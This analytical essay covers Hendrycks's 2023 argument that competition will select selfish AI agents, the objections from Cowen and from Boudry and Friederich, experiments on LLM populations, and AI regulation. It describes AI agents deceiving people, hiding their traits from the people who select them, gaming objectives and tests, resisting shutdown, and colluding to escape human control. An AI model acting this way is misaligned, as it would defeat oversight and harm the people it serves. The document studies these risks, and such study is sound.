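# The 2023 natural selection argument about AI and why its remedies did not become law

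## The 2023 argument and the policy debate it entered

The natural selection argument about AI is the claim that competition among the companies and states that build and use artificial intelligence will favor systems that spread at human expense, even if many developers try to build safe ones. Dan Hendrycks, an American machine learning researcher, made the argument in a March 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. His proposed remedies were safety research, a delay of several decades before AI systems receive rights, government regulation, and cooperation among companies and nations to remove the pressure to compete. Governments started to regulate advanced AI soon afterwards, but most of their rules concern individual AI models and the companies that train them.

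Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that he founded with Oliver Zhang in 2022, the year he finished his doctorate at Berkeley. AI researchers already knew him for technical work, including MMLU, a widely used test of language models' knowledge. The center says in *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* that it does safety research, trains people who want to enter the field, and advocates safety standards. Hendrycks therefore had a policy aim as well as a research interest in writing the paper. He says in a footnote that he wrote it in a simplified style for a wide audience, while most of his writing is for empirical AI researchers. He argues from evolutionary theory, cases such as the rise and fall of web browsers, and invented stories.

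### The argument

Hendrycks is mainly concerned with AI agents, which are systems that act toward a goal with some independence. He mentions flexible behavior, autonomy and the capacity to influence the world directly. Software that runs a company's inbox and can spend from its bank account has these traits to a much greater degree than software that drafts an email for a person to check and send.

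In the paper's central story, companies begin by giving AI agents routine work. The agents do it cheaply and well, and after months without a correction, managers stop checking. They then give the agents larger and vaguer jobs, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. A company that would rather keep people in charge falls behind its rivals, so it follows them or shrinks. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law does better than one told never to break it, because it has more options, and competitors copy whatever does better. After enough rounds of copying, the most widespread and influential agents are selfish ones, and by then people depend on them too much to switch them off easily. An AI is "selfish" in this sense if it behaves in ways that spread itself or similar systems at the expense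 of humans, whether or not it intends to.

This selection argument depends entirely on competition. Hendrycks illustrates this with a happier story, in which one trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a reasonable price, so nobody else has much reason to build a rival version. The laboratory's intentions then shape nearly all the AI in the world. He considers this highly improbable. He also describes the darker story as fictional, speculative and far from certain, so it is best read as an illustration of a mechanism. Whether that mechanism operates depends on premises about variation, copying and success that need separate examination.

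### Structural risk

The idea that competition itself can be dangerous was already in the AI policy literature. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) complained that analysts were sorting risks into misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted a "structural perspective" that considers risks arising from the incentives and relations among many actors. These risks can exist even when no system is faulty and no user is malicious.

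The 2023 argument's best example is a crash in early 2018, in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

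Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest telling the perspectives apart by imagining that one person or organization had behaved better and asking how much the danger would have fallen. It would have fallen a lot if a malicious user were the whole problem, but hardly at all in a structural case, since somebody else in the same position would have done much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may explain more than whatever set the snow moving. Hendrycks reasons the same way when he writes that some developers may succeed in building altruistic AI and still lose to others who build something less altruistic.

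Competition can affect how people build and use AI, as it did in the Uber case, and AI can also change the competition. If AI allowed a state to track another state's missile submarines, for instance, both sides would have more reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The selection argument depends on both effects. Competitive pressure is the loss of market share, money or security that an actor suffers when it is more cautious than its rivals. This pressure favors selfish agents, and as those agents spread, everyone else loses more by being cautious.

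*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article with introducing the idea. It also warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so it seems safer to use "structural" to describe causes than to name a separate category of disasters.

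### The debate in 2023

Hendrycks's paper appeared on March 28, 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On May 30, his Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three competing companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement did not explain how the danger would arise or propose a remedy, and signing it did not oblige the companies to slow down.

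The next day TIME magazine published a short version of the selection argument, Hendrycks's *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023). In this version, a chief executive keeps promoting an AI assistant until the executive's own role is largely nominal. Hendrycks called for government funding for safety research and for regulation before a disaster happens. In his view, the competition within and between nations that makes these remedies necessary also works against even common-sense safety measures. To show the stakes, he cited the growth in corporate investment in AI, from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021.

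In June, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) placed the argument within a broader classification of risks. It divided them into malicious use, an AI race, organizational accidents and rogue AI, and described their causes as intentional, "environmental/structural", accidental and internal respectively. Natural selection among AI systems is one topic under the AI race. A legislator could therefore take the whole overview seriously and act on bioterrorism and laboratory security without addressing the selection argument.

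The paper closest to the later rules, *Frontier AI Regulation*, came out in July. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), 24 authors in all, came from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wrote about "frontier" models, which they defined as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. (Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks.) They proposed processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some means of making developers comply, possibly licenses. They attributed the harms to misuse or accident, the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had found too narrow, but they presented their plan as one part of a broader set of policies.

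They also had to explain how a regulator would recognize such a model before anybody knew what it could do. They suggested starting with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies to a model or its developer. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than had been used to train any model by then. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to use in regulation, and that good data and better algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute.

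On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The law firm Akin Gump, in *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*, counted directives to more than twenty federal agencies, with deadlines of 30 to 365 days. Taylor (2023) reported in *AI Executive Order Sets Foundation for Regulation, Research, and STEM Visa Reforms* that the order also placed new reporting requirements on certain developers. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" had to report to the Commerce Department on training and testing.

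*Executive Order 14110* (2023) is close to the July paper's text in places. Both include, in their lists of dangerous capabilities, helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. The order also uses the figure of 10^26 operations, in a provision about foreign customers of American cloud companies. The same provision sets a second number, 10^20 operations per second, for the speed of the computing cluster. The two are easy to confuse because people use "FLOP" loosely for both an amount of work and a rate. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations, and a real one would take longer because clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum. The drafters may have drawn on the July paper or on a source common to both. Either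 way, the concern that reached the White House was about the single dangerous model, and it included loss of control as well as misuse.

The order departs further from Hendrycks on competition. Biden made it federal policy to promote a "fair, open, and competitive ecosystem" for AI, to stop unlawful collusion, and to keep dominant firms from using their chips, cloud services and data against smaller competitors. Hendrycks had urged companies and nations to cooperate so closely that competitive pressure would disappear. The two aims are partly compatible, since a government can protect small firms and still require every firm to meet the same safety standard. The order also called for work on safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors". But if the selection argument is right, a policy that brings in more developers also strengthens selection by increasing variety and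 rivalry.

### Statutes, orders, treaties and promises

An executive order is only one way for a government to act, and it is fairly easy to undo. Four policy instruments recur in the debate, and they differ in who must obey them and how easily they can be reversed.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who has to obey | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope, private companies included | The legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down |
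| Executive order (US) | The president | Federal agencies; private companies only where the president has legal power over them | A later president revokes it; Congress or a court can also undo it |
| Treaty | Two or more states | The states that join; companies usually through each state's own law | The parties end it or withdraw |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's request | Nobody, as a rule, by force of law | The company drops it |

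A European Union regulation counts as a statute here because it binds companies directly in every member state. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that an American executive order can have the force of law only if the president issues it under a power the president already has. The next president can also cancel it. Biden's AI order had lasted less than fifteen months when Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of others in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

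An instrument's form also does not determine how strict it is. In 2026 Trump signed his own AI order, number 14409. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service describes the order's cybersecurity provisions as expanding voluntary oversight of frontier models without formal licensing.

Competitive pressure weakens voluntary commitments the most, because a company that keeps an expensive promise can lose ground to one that never made it. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for AI companies, called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. A statute can impose the same duty on every company in its territory, but it has much less power over developers abroad. The remaining option is treaties, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no legitimate authority stands above states to enforce a common scheme.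 They thought countries would need to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, and would need the technical means to monitor those lines and the political means to punish violations. They took some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which states negotiated despite their rivalries.

Most of the AI rules that followed in this area place legal duties on a particular AI model or its developer, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. Hendrycks had warned that "steering an AI agent is not the same as steering the system". In his story, a company replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught". It can do this with the same model its law-abiding competitor uses, so a duty that applies to training may not affect that choice. But Hendrycks also held up aviation as an example for AI, and aviation regulators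 approve aircraft one design at a time. A rule about single products can change a whole industry if every competitor has to follow it. The difference between an argument about a competitive system and laws about single models therefore does not by itself prove that the laws failed to address the problem. It remains to examine how much of what Hendrycks asked for legislators enacted, and why they left out the rest.

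## The selection argument, premise by premise

Hendrycks argues from two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. If both are right, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. His main critics grant some version of the first premise and dispute the second.

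Both premises are hedged ("may", "tends to"), so they do not support a confident conclusion without an estimate of how strong the selection is and how regular the tendency is. Hendrycks himself writes that once AI meets the conditions for natural selection, the risk becomes "a question of degree".

### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection can occur without genes or living things. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which Hendrycks adopts. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Languages, car designs and musical genres all meet these conditions, so meeting them is not in itself a sign of danger.

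On variation, Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than a single system that escapes from a laboratory and takes over. Armies, companies and private users will adapt models to their different purposes. Groups of varied models also tend to be more accurate than a single model, which gives developers a reason to keep several.

Retention is easier to satisfy, because Hendrycks needs only some resemblance between one version and the next. Developers build new models on old ones, or train them from scratch with architectures and data that worked before. Rivals also imitate each other. Microsoft's Edge browser, for example, uses the same underlying technology as its competitor, Google's Chrome.

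An AI system's fitness is the rate at which others copy, imitate or adopt it, relative to other kinds of system. Being useful raises fitness, but so does merely seeming useful. If trainers reward answers they believe are right, a model can do well by repeating their mistakes. A system that a business cannot easily do without will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An agent with more money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it.

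In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must vary, it must help to cause differences in how much information individuals leave behind, and the variation must carry over "without developmental bias". Engineers who repair a known fault in every new version of an AI system introduce such a bias. Godfrey-Smith's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for natural selection, so the repairs do not prove that selection has stopped. They do work against it, and there is a way to calculate by how much.

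### The Price equation

The American geneticist George Price found a general equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Hendrycks cites it as the formal basis of the three conditions. In simple notation it is:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is an agent's value for the trait, and w is its fitness, the number of successors it leaves. W is the average fitness, and ΔZ is the change in the trait's average. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The transmission term, E(w × Δz), is the average difference in the trait between agents and their successors, weighted by how many successors each agent leaves.

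Suppose that 10 percent of agents have weak constraints, such as "don't get caught breaking the law", and leave 1.2 successors each, while all the others leave 1.0. Give weakly constrained agents a trait value of 1 and the rest a value of 0, so that the average is simply the weak agents' share. If every successor is an exact copy, the transmission term is zero, and the calculation is short:

- Average fitness: W = 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02
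- Selection term: Cov(w, z) = 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.2 − 1.0) = 0.018
- Change in share: ΔZ = 0.018 / 1.02 = 0.0176

The share of weak agents rises from 10 to 11.8 percent after one generation. The ratio of weak agents to others starts at one to nine and grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, so weak agents exceed half of the population in the thirteenth generation.

If buyers penalize weak constraints so that the fitness of weak agents falls to 0.9, the selection term becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.9 − 1.0) = −0.009. Average fitness is 0.99, and the share of weak agents drops to 9.1 percent after one generation.

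| Generation | Weak agents' share at fitness 1.2 | Weak agents' share at fitness 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 21.7% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 40.8% | 3.7% |
| 13 | 54.3% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 81.0% | 1.3% |

Lewontin's conditions hold equally in both columns. They imply that the population will change, but the direction depends on the sign of the covariance. The result also depends on when buyers start to penalize weak constraints. If they start only in the thirteenth generation, the share takes another 23 generations to fall back below 10 percent.

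Developers can also act through the transmission term. If the fitness of weak agents stays at 1.2 but developers repair one in four of their successors before release, the transmission term is 0.1 × 1.2 × (−0.25) = −0.03, which outweighs the 0.018 from selection. The share of weak agents falls to 8.8 percent even though they still sell better.

These numbers are invented, and real fitness would not stay fixed. Buyers might become warier as deceptive agents spread, or might have no honest alternative left. It is also unclear how long a generation lasts. It could be the year between two product releases, but Hendrycks expects AI systems that modify themselves to go through many generations in minutes.

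### What counts as selfish

Whether 1.2 or 0.9 is closer to the truth depends partly on the trait. Hendrycks defines selfishness by the spread of information, not by motives or wellbeing. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual. But it is selfish as a carrier of information, because it shares much of its genetic information with the hive it protects. For the same reason, Hendrycks usually calls an AI selfish if it helps other AIs but not humans.

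Hendrycks himself gives the hardest case for this definition. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it does not know what a human is. It fits the definition because employers spread the system and it harms workers. But a power loom fits just as well, and Hendrycks compares AI to industrial looms elsewhere in the paper. The loom's owners and the people who buy cheaper cloth are human too, and the definition provides no way to weigh their gains against the weavers' losses.

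If every labor-saving machine counts as selfish, the most influential AI agents will almost certainly be selfish, but that is little evidence of a coming catastrophe. The conclusion becomes alarming, and needs much more support, if the word covers only agents that deceive people, seize power or resist being switched off. Hendrycks accepts that selfishness does not entail power-seeking, collusion or self-preservation, since each of these can sometimes reduce fitness. The broad definition does have the advantage of drawing attention to harm from many employers adopting a system that works exactly as its developer intended, which a search for faulty or malicious systems would miss.

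### Why cooperation might not protect people

Evolution has also produced humans who help strangers and vampire bats that feed their hungry neighbors. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behavior and concludes that they would lead AIs to cooperate with one another but not with us.

One mechanism is reciprocity, in which an individual may help another who is likely to return the favor, or to earn a good reputation. Either way, the other side must have something to offer. Hendrycks thinks that trading with us might be worthwhile for AI systems about as capable as humans, but that far more capable ones would gain as little from us as we gain from ravens.

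Kin selection favors a sacrifice when r × b > c, where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion does not depend on the error.) Between humans and AI systems r is close to zero, so kin selection would favor hardly any sacrifice. But two AI systems built from the same code are close relatives, so kin selection would make them favor each other.

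Group selection works when groups of cooperators defeat groups of selfish individuals. A mixed group of humans and AIs would have this advantage only as long as the humans contributed something, and Hendrycks expects AI-only groups to do better eventually. Group selection also makes conflict between groups more vicious. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops.

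These arguments are reasonable for a late stage, when AI systems surpass people at nearly everything and no longer need them. They are weaker for the early stage, when selection would first have to produce the selfish agents, because an AI system then spreads only if people pay for it, which is a form of reciprocity.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen based his objection on that early stage. In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he observed that evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models and asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 percent, had not presented one.

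Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that, at least for a while, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which one party hires another and uses rewards to influence how hard it works. In theory, such a contract might get the best possible result from an AI that is indifferent to risk. An AI that dislikes risk would shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If it shirked completely, people might stop investing in it, and it would not spread.

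Cowen accepts that some AIs will spread faster than others but objects to the selfishness premise. In the worked example, this amounts to asking why anyone should write 1.2 instead of 0.9. His complaint seems fair, because Hendrycks gives reasons to expect a positive number but doesn't estimate its size.

Cowen's own assumptions also have problems. A contract affects only an agent that values the payment, and it can reward only results the principal can see. An AI can please its user without serving the user's interests, or serve those interests by harming someone else. Cowen says he would not hire a ruthless assistant, but he concedes that the demand for ruthlessness depends on context and wonders about finance bots.

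### Breeding and blind selection

In the most detailed criticism, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions but point out that these are minimal. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which locates an evolving population by how closely it resembles a textbook case of natural selection. In the textbook case, variations are plentiful and mostly small, copying is accurate but not perfect, and each individual inherits from only a few parents. Empires and computer viruses also evolve, but they are marginal cases because empires do not have distinct offspring and most computer viruses do not mutate.

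AI looks marginal too. Companies constantly borrow from each other, so lines of descent become tangled, and engineers make big leaps instead of small random changes. Boudry and Friederich think the most important point is that intelligent agents influence both which variants appear and which survive. These two influences correspond roughly to the two terms of the Price equation. They consider control over survival more consequential.

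They therefore compare AI to domesticated animals, by which they mean species whose reproduction humans control. Dog breeding involves variation, heredity and differential fitness, yet it has mostly produced friendly and obedient animals, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Developers likewise decide which models to release and which to abandon. Domestication does not guarantee safety, because the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. Some people breed fighting dogs, and an army might breed lethal AI.

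On this account, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He supports the selection premise with conditions so broad that dog breeding meets them. But his examples for the selfishness premise, lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds, are products of blind selection. Cuckoos don't show what buyers and engineers will select, so the objection succeeds against that part of his case.

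Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also doubts that AI will acquire animal drives. Living things must constantly maintain themselves, and evolution has given them drives that help them do so. Language models instead produce output for people and take their goals from users' prompts. This is a reason to doubt that such models want to dominate anybody, but it has less force against Hendrycks's definition, under which an AI can be selfish without wanting anything.

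Even if AI developers select traits as breeders do, market competition may limit their choices. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies and states competed. Airlines that neglect safety lose customers, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) argues that rival states, similarly, might want killer robots but not ones that turn on their makers.

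The aviation example is weaker than it looks. Airline passengers care about safety because a crash would harm them, but a company may benefit when its AI agent cheats strangers. Boudry and Friederich also include regulation and liability law among the pressures that kept these technologies safe, so aviation is evidence that rules can change what competition favors. That is close to what Hendrycks wanted the example to show. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its developers do not understand its inner workings well.

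### Is human choice a form of natural selection?

Hendrycks anticipates the comparison with breeding in his appendix. He argues that people who choose under competition do not choose freely. A company selects the AI that keeps it competitive, not the one it would consider safest if it faced less competition. He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development is already natural selection.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI must reflect human values because humans do the choosing, but it does not establish which traits they will choose. A breeder of guide dogs, for example, may breed gentler dogs because of fierce competition. Hendrycks has shown that the covariance in the Price equation is unlikely to be zero, but he also needs it to be positive. He protects the selection premise by counting every market choice as natural selection, but he then cannot assume that natural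 selection in this wide sense produces selfishness.

He adds that anyone who dismisses natural selection must argue that it will not happen or that it will be weak because AI adapts slowly, there are few agents, or there is little competition. But his critics think selection could be strong and favor traits that people want.

Two other arguments in the appendix are more useful because they give reasons to expect a positive covariance. The first is that once a company has built its operations around an agent, it cannot easily get rid of the agent, whatever it later discovers. The second is that an agent that understands how people select AIs could hide the traits they are trying to remove. Boudry and Friederich object that an agent with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, which makes the argument circular. They may be right about an AI that schemes, but a simpler version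 of the argument works without scheming, because people who judge systems by visible results will keep the ones whose faults they fail to notice.

### The dispute in 2026

Evolutionary biologists joined the debate in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment without human control. In May, Boudry welcomed the distinction in his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* because it resembles the one he and Friederich had drawn. He repeated that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He thinks AI remains further from the ecosystem scenario than the biologists suggest.

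The biologists are less relaxed about breeding, however. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research news item about their paper, farmers have selected animals for traits that do not affect human control over their reproduction, but AI developers are likely to select for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control. A cow bred to give more milk, for example, is no harder to fence in.

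This seems to be the best reply to the domestication argument so far, because it does not require blind selection or a developer who wants a selfish system. Boudry and Friederich had noted that GPT-4 did not create GPT-5 by itself. That is less reassuring if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. People could then keep the formal power to approve each release while understanding less of what they approve. The exchange is still going on, and Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that he submitted a condensed version of his reply to the journal that published the biologists' paper.

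### Experiments on selection and competition

Researchers have started to test parts of the argument on language models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts that would win over an audience. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between two versions, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning version. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version. Another model then checked the messages for harmful content.

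With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5 percent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Llama's election statements won 54.9 percent of the time, and disinformation in them rose from 5.08 to 6.41 percent. Harm increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent even as the posts became more popular. El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

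This is some evidence against Cowen's hope that AIs will evolve to please us, since a model that pleases an audience more may also mislead it more. But the harms other than populist rhetoric were fairly rare, and they did not always help the model win. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches gained almost nothing (50.1 percent), yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. Some of the sales and election figures paired in El and Zou's abstract also come from different training runs, and so from different trained models. The experiment also had no population of agents in which some kinds could replace others.

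Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied populations of agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents, all running on the same language model, played a game in which one agent gives some of its resources to another, who receives twice that amount. Everybody gains if all are generous, but each agent has an incentive to keep what it has. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times for each of three models.

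Cooperation increased on average among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, though only three of the five runs succeeded. Those three began with average donations of 50 percent or more, and the two failures began at 44 and 47 percent. GPT-4o agents became slightly less cooperative in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable improvement. So selection among AI agents does not always produce selfishness, even when selfishness is advantageous in the short run. But these agents were cooperating with each other, which Hendrycks also expects, and the game had no humans for them to exploit. Vallinder and Hughes also could not rule out that cooperation rose because Claude wrote more generous strategies each time it revised one, which would be an effect of transmission, not selection.

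Later researchers changed the design instead of repeating it. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents then competed in simulated populations of 12 until only one type remained. When the types started in equal numbers, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. When two thirds of the agents started out aggressive and agents sometimes made random errors, aggressive agents won up to 77 percent of the runs, not much more than their initial share. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a study by Willis and colleagues, which found that newer models made outcomes worse for society in populations of hundreds of agents, but does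 not resolve the conflict between the two results.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the worked example. Twenty agents did arithmetic for pay over 25 rounds. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. New agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. One market fined agents for wrong answers. Another paid the same for right and wrong answers but charged agents for each token, or piece of text, they produced. The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback.

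Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market that fined mistakes and fell from 37 to 10 percent in the market that charged for length. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran the control that Vallinder and Hughes lacked, removing agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. With so few runs, that rise could be chance, but rewriting the prompts may have improved them without any selection.

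Both sides can cite this result. The payment rule determined the direction of change, as Cowen, and Boudry and Friederich, would expect. But nobody in the second market was trying to breed agents that get sums wrong, and the agents needed no motive. Accuracy collapsed because short answers were both cheaper and less accurate. A real customer would soon notice wrong sums, so the worrying cases are those where the damage is harder to see or falls on somebody else.

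### What a policy maker would have to accept

Hendrycks and his main critics agree that AI systems vary, that developers copy successful ones and that competition affects which ones succeed, so a policy maker does not need to decide whether AI markets are truly Darwinian. These points alone do not justify his remedies, and some remedies require much more support than others.

A real possibility that harmful traits will spread before people notice is enough to justify funding safety research. The case for regulation rests on the premise that, without it, weak constraints would be profitable in at least some markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests looking at settings where one agent's loss is another's gain, or where agents compete for a limited resource. El and Zou's results, mostly from simulated audiences, modestly support this premise.

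Asking companies and nations to remove competitive pressure altogether is a bigger step. It makes sense only if penalties and developers' own corrections would be too weak to reverse the trend, or would reach too few of the competitors. None of these experiments tests that. Withholding rights from AI systems depends on a different premise, that people must keep the power to decide which systems to copy and which to delete. Hendrycks could cite his critics Boudry and Friederich in support of this premise. They also say that humans must always control AI reproduction, and that AI systems competing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies.

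## The remedies proposed in 2023 and what they left unspecified

Hendrycks's remedies range from a better way of training a single AI agent to a worldwide end to competition among AI developers. Some are close to what a legislature could enact, but others would need most of their content added first.

### What an enforceable rule contains

An enforceable rule has five elements: who must follow it, what triggers the duty, what they must do, who checks, and what happens if they break it. For a speed limit, these are the driver, driving on a certain road, staying below 50 kilometers an hour, the police, and a fine. A text that lacks one of these elements may still influence people, but it is hard to enforce.

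A law can have all five elements and still be vague. Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance ("drive no faster than 50"), from standards, whose content a court or official works out afterwards ("drive at a reasonable speed"). Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to find the right number beforehand, while standards cost more to use, because drivers must interpret them and courts must apply them to each case. By this reasoning, a rule is worth the extra initial cost when many people will act under it. A standard may suit a handful of AI developers whose technology changes every few months.

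Standards can also guide people before a court is involved. *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* discusses a "reasonable speed" law from a 1917 Ohio case and argues that such a law directs people to work out what the circumstances call for. A driver in fog, for example, knows roughly what to do. Vagueness alone therefore does not make a demand that AI systems be "safe" unenforceable.

The main weakness of standards for Hendrycks's purposes is that much of what they require is decided after somebody has acted. He warned in TIME that if something goes wrong with AI, "we may not get the chance to fix it".

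### Changing the agents

Hendrycks begins with the objectives that developers give AI agents. An agent can satisfy an objective in a way nobody wanted. In one boat-racing game, an AI agent never finished the course, because it scored more points by circling through the same three targets while crashing into other boats and setting itself on fire.

Hendrycks's remedy is a "moral parliament", an assembly simulated by an AI agent in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. In his example, utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total wellbeing, gets 40 percent of the delegates. Kantianism, which insists on certain duties, gets 30 percent, and virtue ethics gets the rest. The utilitarians might want to replace humans with digital beings. The Kantians would forbid that but would not care much whether people lived well. The two groups could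 agree to keep humans and make them as happy as possible. Hendrycks thinks a parliament would probably make catastrophe less likely, but would not guarantee a good result. He does not say who would set the percentages, although he warns against letting a few people choose the objectives of AI.

Giving an agent good objectives may not reveal whether it behaves well only during tests. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during regulatory tests. Hendrycks therefore also proposes safeguards inside the system. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines the actions an agent might take and blocks the immoral ones, whether or not a person is watching. Another is automated inspection, which uses neural networks to search other neural networks for deception or hidden harmful functions. He considers such safeguards necessary but not sufficient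 and expects evolutionary pressure to work against them.

A legislature could fund work on these ideas, but it could hardly require them before engineers have reliable versions. Even then, the central problem in the selection argument would remain. If a conscience makes an agent less profitable, some companies will leave it out unless a law requires all of them to include it, and Hendrycks does not describe such a law.

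### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks also proposes that cooperating AI systems should band together, with human help, against any AI that tries to dominate the rest. He calls this an AI "Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that human groups restrained would-be tyrants in a similar way, helped by weapons that let a weak person defeat a strong one. Hendrycks wants developers to build the technical means for this cooperation early, to avoid repeating the mistake of the internet's designers, who neglected security at the start and left problems that decades of patches have not fully fixed.

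Unlike most of the others, the Leviathan proposal has an enforcer and a sanction. But the enforcers would be AI systems, and Hendrycks admits that the result would be catastrophic if they colluded against humans. This is a serious worry because he expects AIs to cooperate more readily with each other than with us. He suggests designing them to depend on human wellbeing, much as coral and the algae living inside it depend on each other, but says AIs may eventually evolve a way around that too. The Leviathan would also be useless if one AI were stronger than all the others combined.

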